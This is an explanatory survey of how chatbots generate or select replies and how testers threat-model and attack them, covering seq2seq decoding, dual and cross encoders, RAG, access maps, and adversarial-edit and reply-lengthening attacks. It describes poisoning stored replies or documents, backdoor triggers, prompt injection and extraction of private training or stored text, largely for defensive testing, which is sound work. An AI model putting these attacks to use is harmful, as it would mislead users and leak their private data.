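# Attacks on chatbots that generate replies or select them from stored candidates

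## How a chatbot writes a reply or picks a stored one

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Companies use chatbots on helpdesks and in online shops, and many people use them as general assistants. An attack on a chatbot is a deliberate attempt to make it give a reply its operator did not intend or reveal text it should have withheld. Which attacks can work depends a good deal on where the chatbot's replies come from.

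A chatbot can compose a reply with a *generator*, a neural network that writes new text one word or word-piece at a time. It can also use a *selector*, a model that scores the ready-made replies in a *candidate repository*, and return the best match. According to Chen, Liu and colleagues in *A Survey on Dialogue Systems*, generators can produce replies that never appeared in the training conversations, while selectors give informative and fluent ones. Developers started with selection because training a generator took huge collections of text and a great deal of computing power, according to Scotti, Sbattella and Tedesco in *A Primer on Seq2Seq Models for Generative Chatbots*.

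### Writing a reply word by word

The generators in today's chatbots developed from machine translation systems. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) translated English sentences into French with two connected neural networks. The first, the *encoder*, reads the input word by word and updates an internal state, a long list of numbers, after each word. The final state summarizes the whole input. The second network, the *decoder*, starts from that summary and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming first in the output. The program picks a word and feeds it back into the decoder, which computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the program picks a special end marker. In their system, the summary held 8,000 numbers and the French vocabulary had 80,000 words. Researchers call this kind of model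 a sequence-to-sequence, or seq2seq, model.

One fixed-length summary, which *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) also relied on, is a tight squeeze for a long message. Later models added *attention*: for each word of the output, the decoder computes a fresh weighted average of the encoder's states, so that different words can draw on different parts of the input. Most current large language models have no separate encoder at all, and a single network takes in the conversation and continues it. The arithmetic is the same for all of them. If the reply consists of the words w₁ to wₙ, then

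P(reply | message) = P(w₁ | message) × P(w₂ | message, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | message, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A helpdesk bot might receive the message "My laptop has frozen". If its decoder assigns "Try" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, and "rebooting" a probability of 0.5 as the word after "Try", then the reply "Try rebooting" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, ignoring the end marker.

Developers train the network on messages paired with people's real replies. For each pair, they compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the real reply, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce it. If the real reply was "Try rebooting" and the model gave it a probability of 0.30, the loss is −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20. If further training raises the probability of "rebooting" from 0.5 to 0.8, the reply's probability rises to 0.48 and the loss falls to about 0.73. The loss would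 be zero if the model gave the real reply a probability of 1. Researchers often report *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the average loss per word. Before the further training, the perplexity of this two-word reply is about 1.8, roughly as if the model were choosing among 1.8 equally likely words at each step.

This loss rewards imitation of the training conversations and does not measure whether a reply is true or safe. It therefore matters who can add to those conversations (poisoning) and how much of them the finished model can repeat (memorisation).

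A trained model produces probabilities, and a separate procedure, *decoding*, turns these into one reply. Greedy decoding takes the most likely word at every step. In the example, it starts with "Try" and produces a reply with probability 0.30. Suppose the only other possible first word is "Please", with probability 0.4, and that "reboot" follows it with probability 0.9. "Please reboot" then has a probability of 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it rejects "Please" at the first step.

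*Beam search* reduces this risk by keeping several partial replies. At each step it extends every partial reply with every word in the vocabulary, then keeps only the few most probable results. A beam of two is enough to find "Please reboot". It also worked nearly as well as a beam of twelve for translation into French. On BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, the combined output of five of Sutskever and colleagues' models reached 33.0 with greedy decoding, 34.5 with a beam of two and 34.8 with a beam of twelve. The older phrase-based system they compared against scored 33.3.

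*Sampling* draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the helpdesk bot would open with "Try" in about six runs out of ten. Developers usually reduce this randomness. A *temperature* below 1 shifts probability toward the more likely words (at 0.5, the split of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes about 0.69 to 0.31). Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely words. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, say 0.9, so the set is smaller when a few words hold most of the probability. With any of these methods, the same message can get different replies on different runs, so one harmless answer is weak evidence that the next will be harmless too.

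Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, applied the translation design to chat. Their model took the conversation so far as input and generated the next turn. They trained one version on IT helpdesk logs, with common names, numbers and full web addresses removed, and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Perplexity on the helpdesk data was 8, compared with 18 for a simpler model that counts short word sequences. On the subtitles, the figures were 17 and 28. Four people also judged how the subtitle model and CleverBot, a popular chatbot at the time, answered 200 questions. At least three judges preferred the new model on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60. On the rest, the judges rated the answers as tied or disagreed with each other.

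That is a modest win over a weak system. The model was appealing at the time because it learned from raw conversations and could answer questions that were not in its training data, whereas earlier systems needed a long pipeline of hand-written rules for each narrow domain. The paper also openly reported the model's weak points. For example, the model answered that it was a lawyer when asked for its job, but a doctor when the question was reworded.

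### Why the replies were so bland

Early seq2seq chatbots also tended to rank "I don't know" above more specific answers, a well-known fault that researchers came to call the "I don't know" problem. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines. For the question "what is your name", the model ranked "I don't know" first, with an average log-probability of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert" (values closer to zero are likelier). It also ranked "I don't know" first for a question about age, far ahead of "Twenty-five".

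The data were partly the cause, since 0.45% of all sentences in their training set contained "I don't know", a high share for a single phrase. But much of the effect also comes from how probability is divided among possible replies. Suppose that nine in ten people who are asked their name give one, and that their answers are spread evenly over a thousand names. Each of those answers then has a probability of 0.0009. A stock phrase that only one person in fifty uses has a probability of 0.02, more than twenty times as high. So even a model that has learned the proportions perfectly will rank the stock phrase first, and a decoder that searches for the most probable reply will return it.

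Li and colleagues proposed a different score at decoding time:

log P(reply | message) − λ log P(reply)

The second term penalises replies that are common whatever the message, and λ sets how heavily. It also penalised ordinary fluent sentences, so it had to be confined to the opening words to keep the output grammatical. A variant that worked better on Twitter data first generated a long list of candidate replies, then re-ranked them partly by how well each reply predicted the message. The number of distinct word pairs, as a share of all words generated, rose from 0.107 to 0.270, and BLEU rose from 4.31 to 5.22.

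Larger models still produced repetitive or incoherent text, depending on how their words were chosen. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tested GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year, and found that beam search made it repeat itself in loops, with each repetition of a phrase making the next more probable. Unrestricted sampling made the text incoherent instead. Tens of thousands of words in the vocabulary are each very unlikely at any given point, but their combined probability is high enough that the program occasionally draws one, and the text after it goes off course. The paper proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy and concluded that the most probable text is the wrong target in open-ended writing.

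Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, disagreed in part. They had a model with 2.7 billion parameters chat with itself, and asked people which transcripts showed the more engaging speaker. When they prevented the model from ending a reply before 20 tokens (words or word-pieces), people preferred it to the unconstrained version by 83% to 17%. With that constraint in place, beam search and top-k sampling did equally well. Much of the blandness seems to have come from the decoding settings rather than from anything the model had failed to learn. A tester therefore can't identify the system under test by the model's name alone, because the same model can behave quite differently under other settings.

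### Picking a stored reply

A selector picks a stored reply instead of writing one. To choose, it scores how well each stored reply fits the conversation, usually with a *dual encoder* (many papers write "bi-encoder"). One encoder turns the message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, and another does the same for each stored reply. The score is the dot product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying them position by position and adding up the results.

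In a simplified example where each embedding is a list of only two numbers, "My laptop has frozen" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Reply A, "Hold down the power button for ten seconds", has (0.9, 0.4), and Reply B, "You can return a laptop within 30 days", has (0.2, 0.95).

- Score of A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96
- Score of B: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.16 + 0.57 = 0.73

The chatbot returns A. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers (768 in a common 2019 model), but the sum works the same way. The scores only rank the candidates, so if the repository held nothing about frozen laptops, the chatbot would still return the highest-scoring reply unless its developers had added a minimum score or some other check.

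Training a selector resembles training a generator. The developers convert the scores into probabilities, here about 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B, and use the negative logarithm of the right reply's probability as the loss. They usually don't need to collect wrong replies separately, because they can use the right replies to other messages in the same training batch. Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019) found in *Poly-encoders* that using more wrong replies helped. Their dual encoder put the right reply first in 81.0% of cases with 31 wrong replies per message, and in 83.3% with 511.

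The main advantage of a dual encoder is speed. The embedding of a stored reply does not depend on the message, so the operator can compute all the reply embeddings in advance. Each new message then requires only one run of the encoder and many quick multiplications. The disadvantage is that the model never encodes the message and the reply together.

A *cross-encoder* does see them side by side. It joins the two texts into one input, so that every word of the reply can interact with every word of the message, and produces a single score. This tends to be more accurate, but nothing can be ready in advance, and the whole network must run once for every candidate. The *poly-encoder* of Humeau and colleagues is a compromise. It still stores one embedding per reply but represents the message by several, up to 360 in their tests. The reply's embedding determines how to weight and combine these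 before the final dot product. They compared all three on ConvAI2, a collection of small talk between people who had each received a character to play, and timed them on a single graphics processor of the period:

| Selector | Right reply ranked first out of 20 | Time for 1,000 candidates | Time for 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | 84.8% | 19 ms | 22 ms |
| Poly-encoder, 360 embeddings | 86.8% | 57 ms | 88 ms |
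| Cross-encoder | 87.9% | 2.6 s | over 4 min (estimated) |

A cross-encoder's extra three percentage points of accuracy are useful, but customers won't wait four minutes for a reply. The common solution is to have a fast method search the whole store for a shortlist, which a slower model then re-ranks. At the speeds in the table, a cross-encoder would re-rank a shortlist of 100 in about a quarter of a second. Roller and colleagues did something similar when they let a chatbot look things up in Wikipedia. A word-matching index found candidate passages, and a neural selector then chose one sentence. The two stages need separate tests, because an entry that misses the shortlist cannot be chosen, however highly the re-ranker would have scored it.

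### Measuring a selector

The standard measure is *recall@k*, the share of test cases in which the right reply is among the k that the selector ranks highest. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, used it on 930,000 two-person conversations they had extracted from chat rooms where users of the Ubuntu operating system help each other. Each test gave the selector part of a conversation and ten possible next lines, the real one and nine from elsewhere. Their best model, an early dual encoder, reached a recall@1 of 60.4%, a recall@2 of 74.5% and a recall@5 of 92.6%. Guessing would give 10%, 20% and 50%. A simple method that compares the words in the conversation with those in each candidate line reached a recall@1 of 41.0%.

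It is easy to read too much into recall@k. The nine wrong replies were random lines, most of which presumably had nothing to do with the user's problem. Telling the right reply from a similar wrong one is much harder, and Lowe and colleagues suggested using similar wrong replies as a next step. The number of candidates also matters. The ConvAI2 test offers 20, whereas a working system built on the same data would search more than 100,000. Recall@k also counts only the original reply as correct, even when another candidate would have served just as well.

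Still, the measure was a large part of why researchers worked on selection in 2015. Lowe and colleagues doubted that generators were good enough yet and saw no sound way to grade them. BLEU gives a very low score to a sensible reply that shares no words with the recorded one, and human judging is slow and expensive. Selection at least let researchers check the chatbot's choice against a right answer.

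In *Retrieve and Refine*, Weston, Dinan and Miller (2018) point out that a chatbot that selects stored replies can give a valid reply only if one is already in its set, and that it cannot adjust a stored reply to the conversation. In one of their examples, a speaker called Regina asks George whether he enjoys dance, and the selector, replying as George, chooses "hello george my name is pink". This is a human sentence, but it greets the wrong person, gives the wrong name and doesn't answer the question. A larger repository makes such failures rarer but cannot eliminate them, because no finite set of replies covers every name, date and order number that a customer might mention.

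### Searching first, then writing

Weston and colleagues combined the two methods because each was strong where the other was weak. A selector chose a stored reply, which was attached to the generator's input, and the generator wrote the final version. People who chatted with the systems rated how engaging they were on a scale up to 5. The plain generator got 2.70, the plain selector 3.66 and the best combination 3.80. The gain over selection alone was small, and the combination often copied the stored reply. In 53% of cases, its output shared more than 80% of its words with that reply. Without special measures, the generator had tended to largely ignore the stored reply.

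Later results were less favourable to combining selection with generation. In the self-chat tests of Roller and colleagues, selection alone beat a small generator by 67% to 33%. It also beat the combination, though not by a statistically significant margin. They warned that larger models or other settings could change the order. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) reports a failed attempt at the same combination and describes an alternative in which a selector supplies most of the replies, another model checks whether the chosen reply fits, and a generator writes one only when it does not. The paper favours the selector because an operator can control what is in the repository.

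The version that lasted stores documents instead of replies. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed an embedding for each. When a question comes in, a dual encoder finds the handful of passages with the highest scores. The program joins each passage to the question, and a seq2seq model writes an answer from the two together. To combine the passages, the system weights each by how well it matched:

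P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

If two passages have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and an answer has a probability of 0.5 given the first and 0.1 given the second, the answer's total probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. During training, both the generator and the question encoder learned from this sum, so nobody had to label the right passage. This method is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Current systems usually skip the joint training and the weighted sum, and place the passages they find in the input of a large language model.

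On Natural Questions, a test made of real search queries, RAG gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for a far larger model that answered from its parameters alone. When people compared quiz clues written with and without the search, they found the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other version more factual in 7.1%. The operator can also update what the system knows by replacing the document collection, without training the model again. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, RAG still answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items correctly. The generator therefore still uses what it learned in training, so a clean document collection does not fully determine what the chatbot can say.

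In 2026, the basic pattern for chatbots that need knowledge from outside their training data is still to search first and then write a reply. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers the full pipeline, from splitting documents into chunks and indexing them to forming a search query and generating the answer. Recall@k is still among its standard measures, now alongside scores for *faithfulness*, which is whether the answer sticks to what the search found. The stores have become more varied and can hold code, tables or images as well as text. Some hold a record of the system's own past, and *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) deals with re-ranking for the long-term memory of AI agents. Selecting a finished reply still makes sense where an operator wants to approve every sentence beforehand.

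The main change since 2020 is that the language model can start searches itself. In the original design, each message triggered one search and the generator used whatever came back. In *agentic* RAG, the model can search, read the results, rephrase the query and search again, or answer without searching. Developers can build such loops with frameworks such as LangGraph and LlamaIndex, both cited in *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG. The extra rounds take more time and computation, and *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compares agentic RAG with other kinds of RAG experimentally. Text from one search can also shape the next query, so a single stored passage may influence more than the answer it first appears in.

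## Mapping who can change or read each part of a chatbot

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they can access and what they want. Testers need one before they start, because a chatbot that withstands attacks typed into the chat window may still be vulnerable to someone who can edit its stored replies.

*Chatbot Security and Privacy in the Age of Personal Assistants* (Ye and Li, 2020) divides a chatbot into four modules. The client module is what the user interacts with, such as an app, a website or a smart speaker. The communication module carries messages between the parts. The response generation module interprets the message and either generates a reply with a seq2seq model or selects one from a repository of candidates. The database module stores message history, user preferences and other facts.

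Many of the attacks they list would work against almost any online service, such as flooding the server with requests or slipping commands into a database query. Five concern the chatbot's replies:

- **Out-of-domain attacks.** The attacker looks for subjects the chatbot handles badly, such as car rental for a bot that books flights.
- **Adversarial text.** A crafted message makes the chatbot reply with something false or offensive.
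- **Tampered language models.** A developer unknowingly builds on a model with a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.
- **Feedback engineering.** The attacker gives misleading feedback to a chatbot that learns from its users.
- **Knowledge-graph poisoning.** The attacker corrupts the facts a chatbot looks up, for instance so that a shop's bot recommends one company's products over a rival's.

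The privacy risks Ye and Li describe come mostly from recordings, network traffic and break-ins, and hardly at all from the chatbot's own answers. They don't discuss chatbots memorising training conversations. They also leave out candidate replies planted in the repository, even though they name it as one of the two sources of replies.

Nakano, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems Engineering*, still cite this division for security and add prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into the text a language model reads. But the four modules are too coarse for testing replies, because "database" covers both a reply that only staff can edit and a memory that any user can change by chatting.

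### Who can write to each part, and who can read it

A finer map lists the components that shape a reply:

| Component | Who can usually write to it | Who can usually read from it | What an attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | Any user | The operator | A chosen, harmful or useless reply; private data from the rest of the model's input |
| Chat history and memory | The user; anyone whose text the chatbot saves | The user; other users if the separation fails | The same, but lasting into later chats |
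| Training conversations | Past users, data suppliers, developers | Developers; users, as far as the generator repeats them | A chosen or harmful reply, perhaps behind a trigger; private data |
| User feedback | Anyone who can rate a reply | Developers | A harmful or useless reply after retraining |
| Repository entries | Staff and suppliers; users, if the system saves past replies | Staff; users, one reply at a time | A chosen reply, word for word; private data |
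| Selector | Developers; the model's supplier | Developers; everyone, if the model is public | A useless reply, or a chosen one from the store |
| Generator weights | Developers; the model's supplier | Developers; everyone, if the weights are public | A chosen or harmful reply; private data from training |

In a *chosen* reply, the attacker decides the content, such as a false phone number. A *harmful* reply contains an insult or dangerous advice, and the attacker doesn't much care about the wording. A *useless* reply refuses a reasonable question or answers a different one.

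People can change or read parts of a chatbot without direct access to them. A customer adds to the training data if the operator later trains on customer chats. A patient user can also copy a repository of stored replies by asking many questions. That matters if the entries are private, as with the South Korean chatbot Iruda, which drew its replies from real people's messages.

Write access often comes without read access. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as the realistic case, where the attacker can upload documents to a store but can't read or delete the others. The attacker's entry must then score higher than entries the attacker has never seen, and the correct entry stays in the store.

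Some attacks require access to more than one row. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its AI 100-2 report on attacks against machine learning that backdoor attacks typically need control of both the training data and the later input. Testing the two separately would miss them. NIST also notes that a large language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Any memory or document that enters the generator's input can therefore act as an instruction, much like the user's message.

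### An invented example: the hotel assistant

Suppose a hotel chain runs an assistant on its website. The assistant has a repository of 5,000 approved replies, and a selector returns the best match if its score is high enough. Otherwise a generator writes the reply. The developers built the generator by taking a model that anyone can download and fine-tuning it (training it further) on 200,000 conversations between guests and reception staff. The assistant also remembers details about logged-in guests, such as a nut allergy or a preference for quiet rooms, and adds them to the generator's input. Visitors can rate replies, and every three months the developers retrain the generator on well-rated chats.

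| Component | Who can write to it | Who can read from it | A result to test for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | Any visitor, without logging in | Support staff | The assistant promises a free upgrade (chosen reply) |
| Memory of preferences | The guest; reception staff, who add notes | The guest; staff; another guest if the software loads the wrong profile | A stranger learns of a guest's allergy (private data) |
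| 200,000 training conversations | Past guests and reception staff | Developers; perhaps anyone who chats | The generator repeats a guest's phone number (private data) |
| Ratings | Any visitor | Developers | The assistant is rude after the next retraining (harmful reply) |
| 5,000 approved replies | Two editors; an outside translation agency | Anyone, one reply at a time | Guests receive a fraudster's bank details (chosen reply) |
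| Selector, a public model used unchanged | Developers; the model's maker | Anyone | A question about a fire alarm gets the checkout times (useless reply) |
| Generator weights | Developers; the base model's maker | Developers; anyone, for the base model | A trigger phrase produces abuse (harmful reply) |

The translation agency is easy to forget, but if the editors approve the English text and nobody checks the translations, the agency decides the final wording that many guests read. An attacker who poisons a translated reply doesn't need a clever prompt, because the selector sends the reply verbatim.

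Ratings give any visitor a possible way to influence the chatbot's training data. A visitor with no special access who holds 20 chats a day for ten days, and rates them all highly, offers the developers 200 new training conversations, equal to 0.1% of the original set. Testing is needed to determine whether so small a share could change the generator's behaviour.

### How much the attacker can see

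The table doesn't show how much an attacker knows about the models. NIST defines a *white-box* attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. A *black-box* attacker can send queries but knows little or nothing else. *Gray-box* attacks fall in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interfaces open to ordinary users.

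An attacker's access to a generator also depends on whether the interface returns word probabilities or only text. Hiding the probabilities makes a leak slower to find but doesn't remove it. Suppose the assistant would give a particular reply, containing a guest's phone number, with probability 0.001. An attacker who can have the model score that exact reply learns that probability from a single query. An attacker who sees only text has to keep asking, and after 1,000 independent tries still has about a 37% chance of never having seen the phone number.

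Papers can use the same label for attackers with different access. This happens in work on membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given text is in the store (or was in the training data). *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) covers a text-only attacker and a "gray-box" one who sees word probabilities. The gray-box attacker can also train an attack model on part of the real data, so any advantage can't be attributed to the probabilities alone. In *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a "black-box" attacker on the retriever sees the ranked list of documents the retriever returns. In *E-MIA* (2026), a black-box attacker sees only the final answer, but already has the full text of the document in question. One of the attackers in *DCMI* (2025) uses only "yes" and "no" answers.

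The hotel assistant returns only text, so an attack that needs the ranked list doesn't transfer to it directly. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) also distinguishes access to the model from prior knowledge of the data. A former receptionist, for example, may have no technical access but still remember enough of the old conversations to ask well-targeted questions.

A successful published attack is relevant to any attacker with at least the access it required, if the target system is similar. But a defence that works against attackers with little access may fail against those with more. For example, a filter that stops attackers who can only send text may not stop someone who has the model's weights, and NIST describes a history of defences that seemed to work against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. The hotel's own testers should therefore use all the access they have.

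Secrecy gives only partial protection. NIST describes attackers who prepare their inputs on a different model that they have full access to, then try them on the target. Attackers targeting the hotel's chatbot could practise on the public base model. They could also download the selector and compute its scores themselves, though they would have to guess or collect the stored replies.

A chatbot's settings can change whether an attack succeeds, even when the attacker's access stays the same. According to *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), simple changes to the system's instructions made two earlier membership attacks little better than guessing. Those attacks asked fairly direct questions, whereas *E-MIA* disguises its probes as ordinary reading-comprehension questions. Blocking the older attacks is therefore weak evidence that an instruction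 will stop newer ones.

### Where the published classifications fit

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and the capability they require. OWASP, an open community of security practitioners, ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models, and OWASP (2026) published its latest edition in August. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, follow text through a RAG system and mark the points, S1 to S4, where an attacker can act. The nearest categories for the attacks in the hotel table are:

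| Attack | NIST | OWASP | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message crafted to force a generated reply | Direct prompting attack | Prompt injection | Outside their scope |
| Reworded message that gets the wrong stored reply | Evasion | Vector and embedding weaknesses, loosely | Retrieval manipulation (S2) |
| Planted reply, document or memory | Indirect prompt injection, if a generator reads it | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Knowledge poisoning (S1) |
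| Poisoned training conversations or feedback | Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Outside their scope, unless they corrupt the retriever |
| Generator repeats training text | Training data extraction | Sensitive information disclosure | Outside their scope |
| Replies reveal stored text | Data extraction | Sensitive information disclosure | Private knowledge extraction (S4) |

NIST covers the models themselves most widely, but treats ordinary attacks on the servers as a matter for traditional cybersecurity. The attacker goals it lists for generative systems largely match the gains in the component table. Integrity covers replies chosen by the attacker, availability covers many useless replies, and privacy covers private data. A fourth goal, misuse, is getting around the owner's restrictions on a system's output. NIST also separates generative AI from predictive AI, which labels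 or scores things. A selector is closer to predictive AI, so someone testing a selector who reads only the generative half will miss the work on evasion.

OWASP's list is better suited to a conversation with developers. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the top three as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more permissions or freedom than it needs. The security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes make up three quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents one quarter. The ranks are therefore not probabilities for any particular chatbot. Invicti also reports that prompt injection would have dropped off the list if only incidents had counted. OWASP attributes the low number of recorded incidents to good defences, but it could also mean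 that many such attacks never reach a public database.

A test report should also state which edition of the OWASP list it uses. The 2025 entry for "LLM08" is *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, but in the 2026 list "LLM08" means exposure of hidden context, such as the developer's instructions.

Xu and colleagues give the most detail on stores. They reviewed 135 studies and found 42 attacks that begin by poisoning the store, but only four defences that work mainly at that point. Many later-stage defences also try to filter out poisoned text after the search has found it, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. Xu and colleagues also ask whether an attacker targets questions known in advance or any future question on a subject. They want researchers to state, for every test, the attacker's access and budget, the system's set-up and whether the attacker knew about the defence.

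For the hotel, one such statement might read: "A translator at the agency can change up to five stored replies and can download the selector, but can't see guests' messages. The translator wants guests who ask about paying a deposit, however they word the question, to receive false bank details." In Xu and colleagues' scheme, this is an integrity attack through the store, aimed at unknown future questions. Of the 56 defence studies they reviewed, only two deal with attacks aimed at such questions, and both protect private text rather than the accuracy of replies. Defences built for known questions may still help, but the hotel would have to test them on deposit questions its developers had not seen.

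## Testing whether a crafted message can force a generated reply

The easiest way to attack a chatbot is through the current message, since any user can write one. Changing a few words may be enough to make the reply go wrong. Getting one particular reply is harder, because the attacker has to find a message that produces it. It is harder still to get an insult from the chatbot with a message so ordinary that neither a person nor a filter would object to it.

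Researchers built tests for all three between 2018 and 2023. The largest chatbot tested had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, so the success rates can't replace testing a chatbot built in 2026. Testers can still reuse the designs, but they could also repeat the same scoring mistakes.

### Changing the reply with a small edit

A helpdesk bot should give the same advice if a customer accidentally swaps two words, and different advice if the customer adds "not". Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested for both behaviors. They trained two generators on the Ubuntu helpdesk conversations and edited the test messages in seven ways, five that kept the meaning, at least roughly, and two that reversed it.

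Their score compares the technical verbs and nouns in the chatbot's reply with those in the human helper's real reply. It is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when the reply misses the right words and when it adds wrong ones. One of the generators, called VHRED, got these results:

| Edit to the message | Should the reply change? | Verb score | Noun score | Verb score after retraining on this edit |
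|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.94 | 3.52 | – |
| Neighbouring words swapped | No | 6.10 | 3.42 | 6.47 |
| Common words dropped | No | 5.49 | 3.44 | 6.23 |
| Words replaced by synonyms | No | 5.38 | 3.18 | 6.39 |
| Grammar mistakes added | No | 5.60 | 3.09 | 5.93 |
| Sentences paraphrased by a neural network | No | 4.25 | 2.48 | 5.89 |
| First verb negated | Yes | 6.06 | 3.42 | 5.01 |
| A word replaced by its opposite | Yes | 5.85 | 3.56 | 5.43 |

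The paraphrases did the most damage and cut the verb score by 28%. Part of that may be due to imperfect paraphrasing. People rated how well the paraphrases kept the original meaning at 3.26 out of 5 on average, so some had probably lost information the chatbot needed.

The two edits that reversed the meaning exposed a different weakness. The score measures agreement with the helper's answer to the original message, so a chatbot that understood the added "not" should have scored lower, but neither the verb score nor the noun score changed by a statistically significant amount. The wording of the replies changed about as much after a negation as after a word swap, which is only a typing slip. On a similarity scale where 1 means no difference, the replies before and after the edit scored 0.69 for a negation and 0.71 for a word swap.

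All of these scores are low. The chatbot scored about 6 out of 100 on clean messages, meaning it seldom used the technical words that the human helper had used, and most of the edits lowered that score slightly.

Niu and Bansal then retrained the generator on edited messages. For the harmless edits, they simply paired each edited message with the original reply. For the edits that reversed the meaning, they added a penalty to the loss:

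max(0, 0.1 + log P(reply | edited message) − log P(reply | original message))

The penalty disappears once the original reply is at least 11% more probable after the original message than after the edited one (*e* to the power 0.1 is about 1.11). After this training, negation lowered the verb score to 5.01, as it should. Training on all five harmless edits together also raised the verb score on clean messages to 6.74, and people preferred the retrained chatbot's replies in 49% of pairs and the original's in 28%. When the chatbot was trained on negation instead, people preferred the original by 41% to 34%.

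A chatbot can also pass the harmless-edit test because it hardly uses the text. Niu and Bansal tried a third system, in which two bots, each with a private list, chat to find the one entry that both lists contain. The bots succeeded in 94% of conversations, and in 95% when the researchers replaced every word except the names of entries with random words. A tester therefore needs both harmless edits and edits that change the meaning. For the hotel assistant, the tester could send "I'm allergic to nuts" once with a typing mistake and once as "I'm not allergic to nuts".

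Because Niu and Bansal used greedy decoding, any change in a reply came from the edit. Most current chatbots sample their replies, so the tester should first send the unedited message several times to see how much the replies vary without an edit. Otherwise ordinary randomness will look like sensitivity to typos.

Sensitivity to grammar mistakes, an early weakness, probably matters less today. When Niu and Bansal rebuilt VHRED to read word-pieces instead of whole words, grammar mistakes no longer lowered its scores significantly, even without retraining. Current language models also read word-pieces. However, the change did not fix the problems caused by the other edits, whose effects need to be measured again on each chatbot.

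An attacker who has the model's parameters can use them to choose edits instead of editing at random. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) used the model's *gradient*, which shows how the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so their program adjusted the words' embeddings a little at a time and moved them back to the embeddings of real words at every step. A penalty kept most of the message unchanged. When the program converted the embeddings to real words only at the end, the words the researchers wanted did not appear in any of 100 attempts.

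The tests used a summariser and a translator, which share the seq2seq design with early chatbots. On news sentences of about 30 words, changing two words on average produced a summary that differed from the original summary at every word position in 86% of cases. The attack could also force a randomly chosen word into the summary 99.8% of the time. It succeeded 96.5% of the time with two chosen words and 43.0% with three, where it changed about nine words of the input.

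Two outputs can differ at every position and still mean nearly the same thing, as "Reboot it" and "Please reboot it" do, so this result is weaker than it sounds. The edits also often damaged the message. In one example, the program replaced "Asia" with a person's name, so a summary that leaves out Asia is not an error. Cheng and colleagues defended their edits by showing that only 2.2% changed the sentence's sentiment, but an edit can change what a sentence is about without changing its sentiment. They also found that a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, was harder to manipulate, with a 17% lower success rate for one chosen word.

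### Making the reply too long

Some attackers may prefer a very long reply, which wastes the operator's computing time and the user's patience. In *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) used the parameters of small versions of three pretrained models, DialoGPT, BART and T5, to attack them. Their program replaced up to five words in the latest message, but none in the chat history, to make both the marker that ends a reply and a suitable reference reply less probable. DialoGPT's average reply grew from 12 to 29 tokens on one collection of small talk, and T5's from 15 to 39 on another.

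Those lengths are solid evidence because anyone can count tokens. The success rates, between 48% and 98%, are much weaker evidence. An attack counted as successful if the edited message stayed similar to the original and the reply's overlap with the reference fell by any amount. Extra words tend to reduce overlap even when they make sense. On BART, even choosing randomly among the candidate edits succeeded in 30% to 61% of cases.

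In one conversation that Li and colleagues chose to illustrate the problem, a user described how to cook salmon. The chatbot replied that it was not a big fan of fish, although it had said two turns earlier that it loved fish. After the edit, the chatbot praised the recipe and asked about side dishes.

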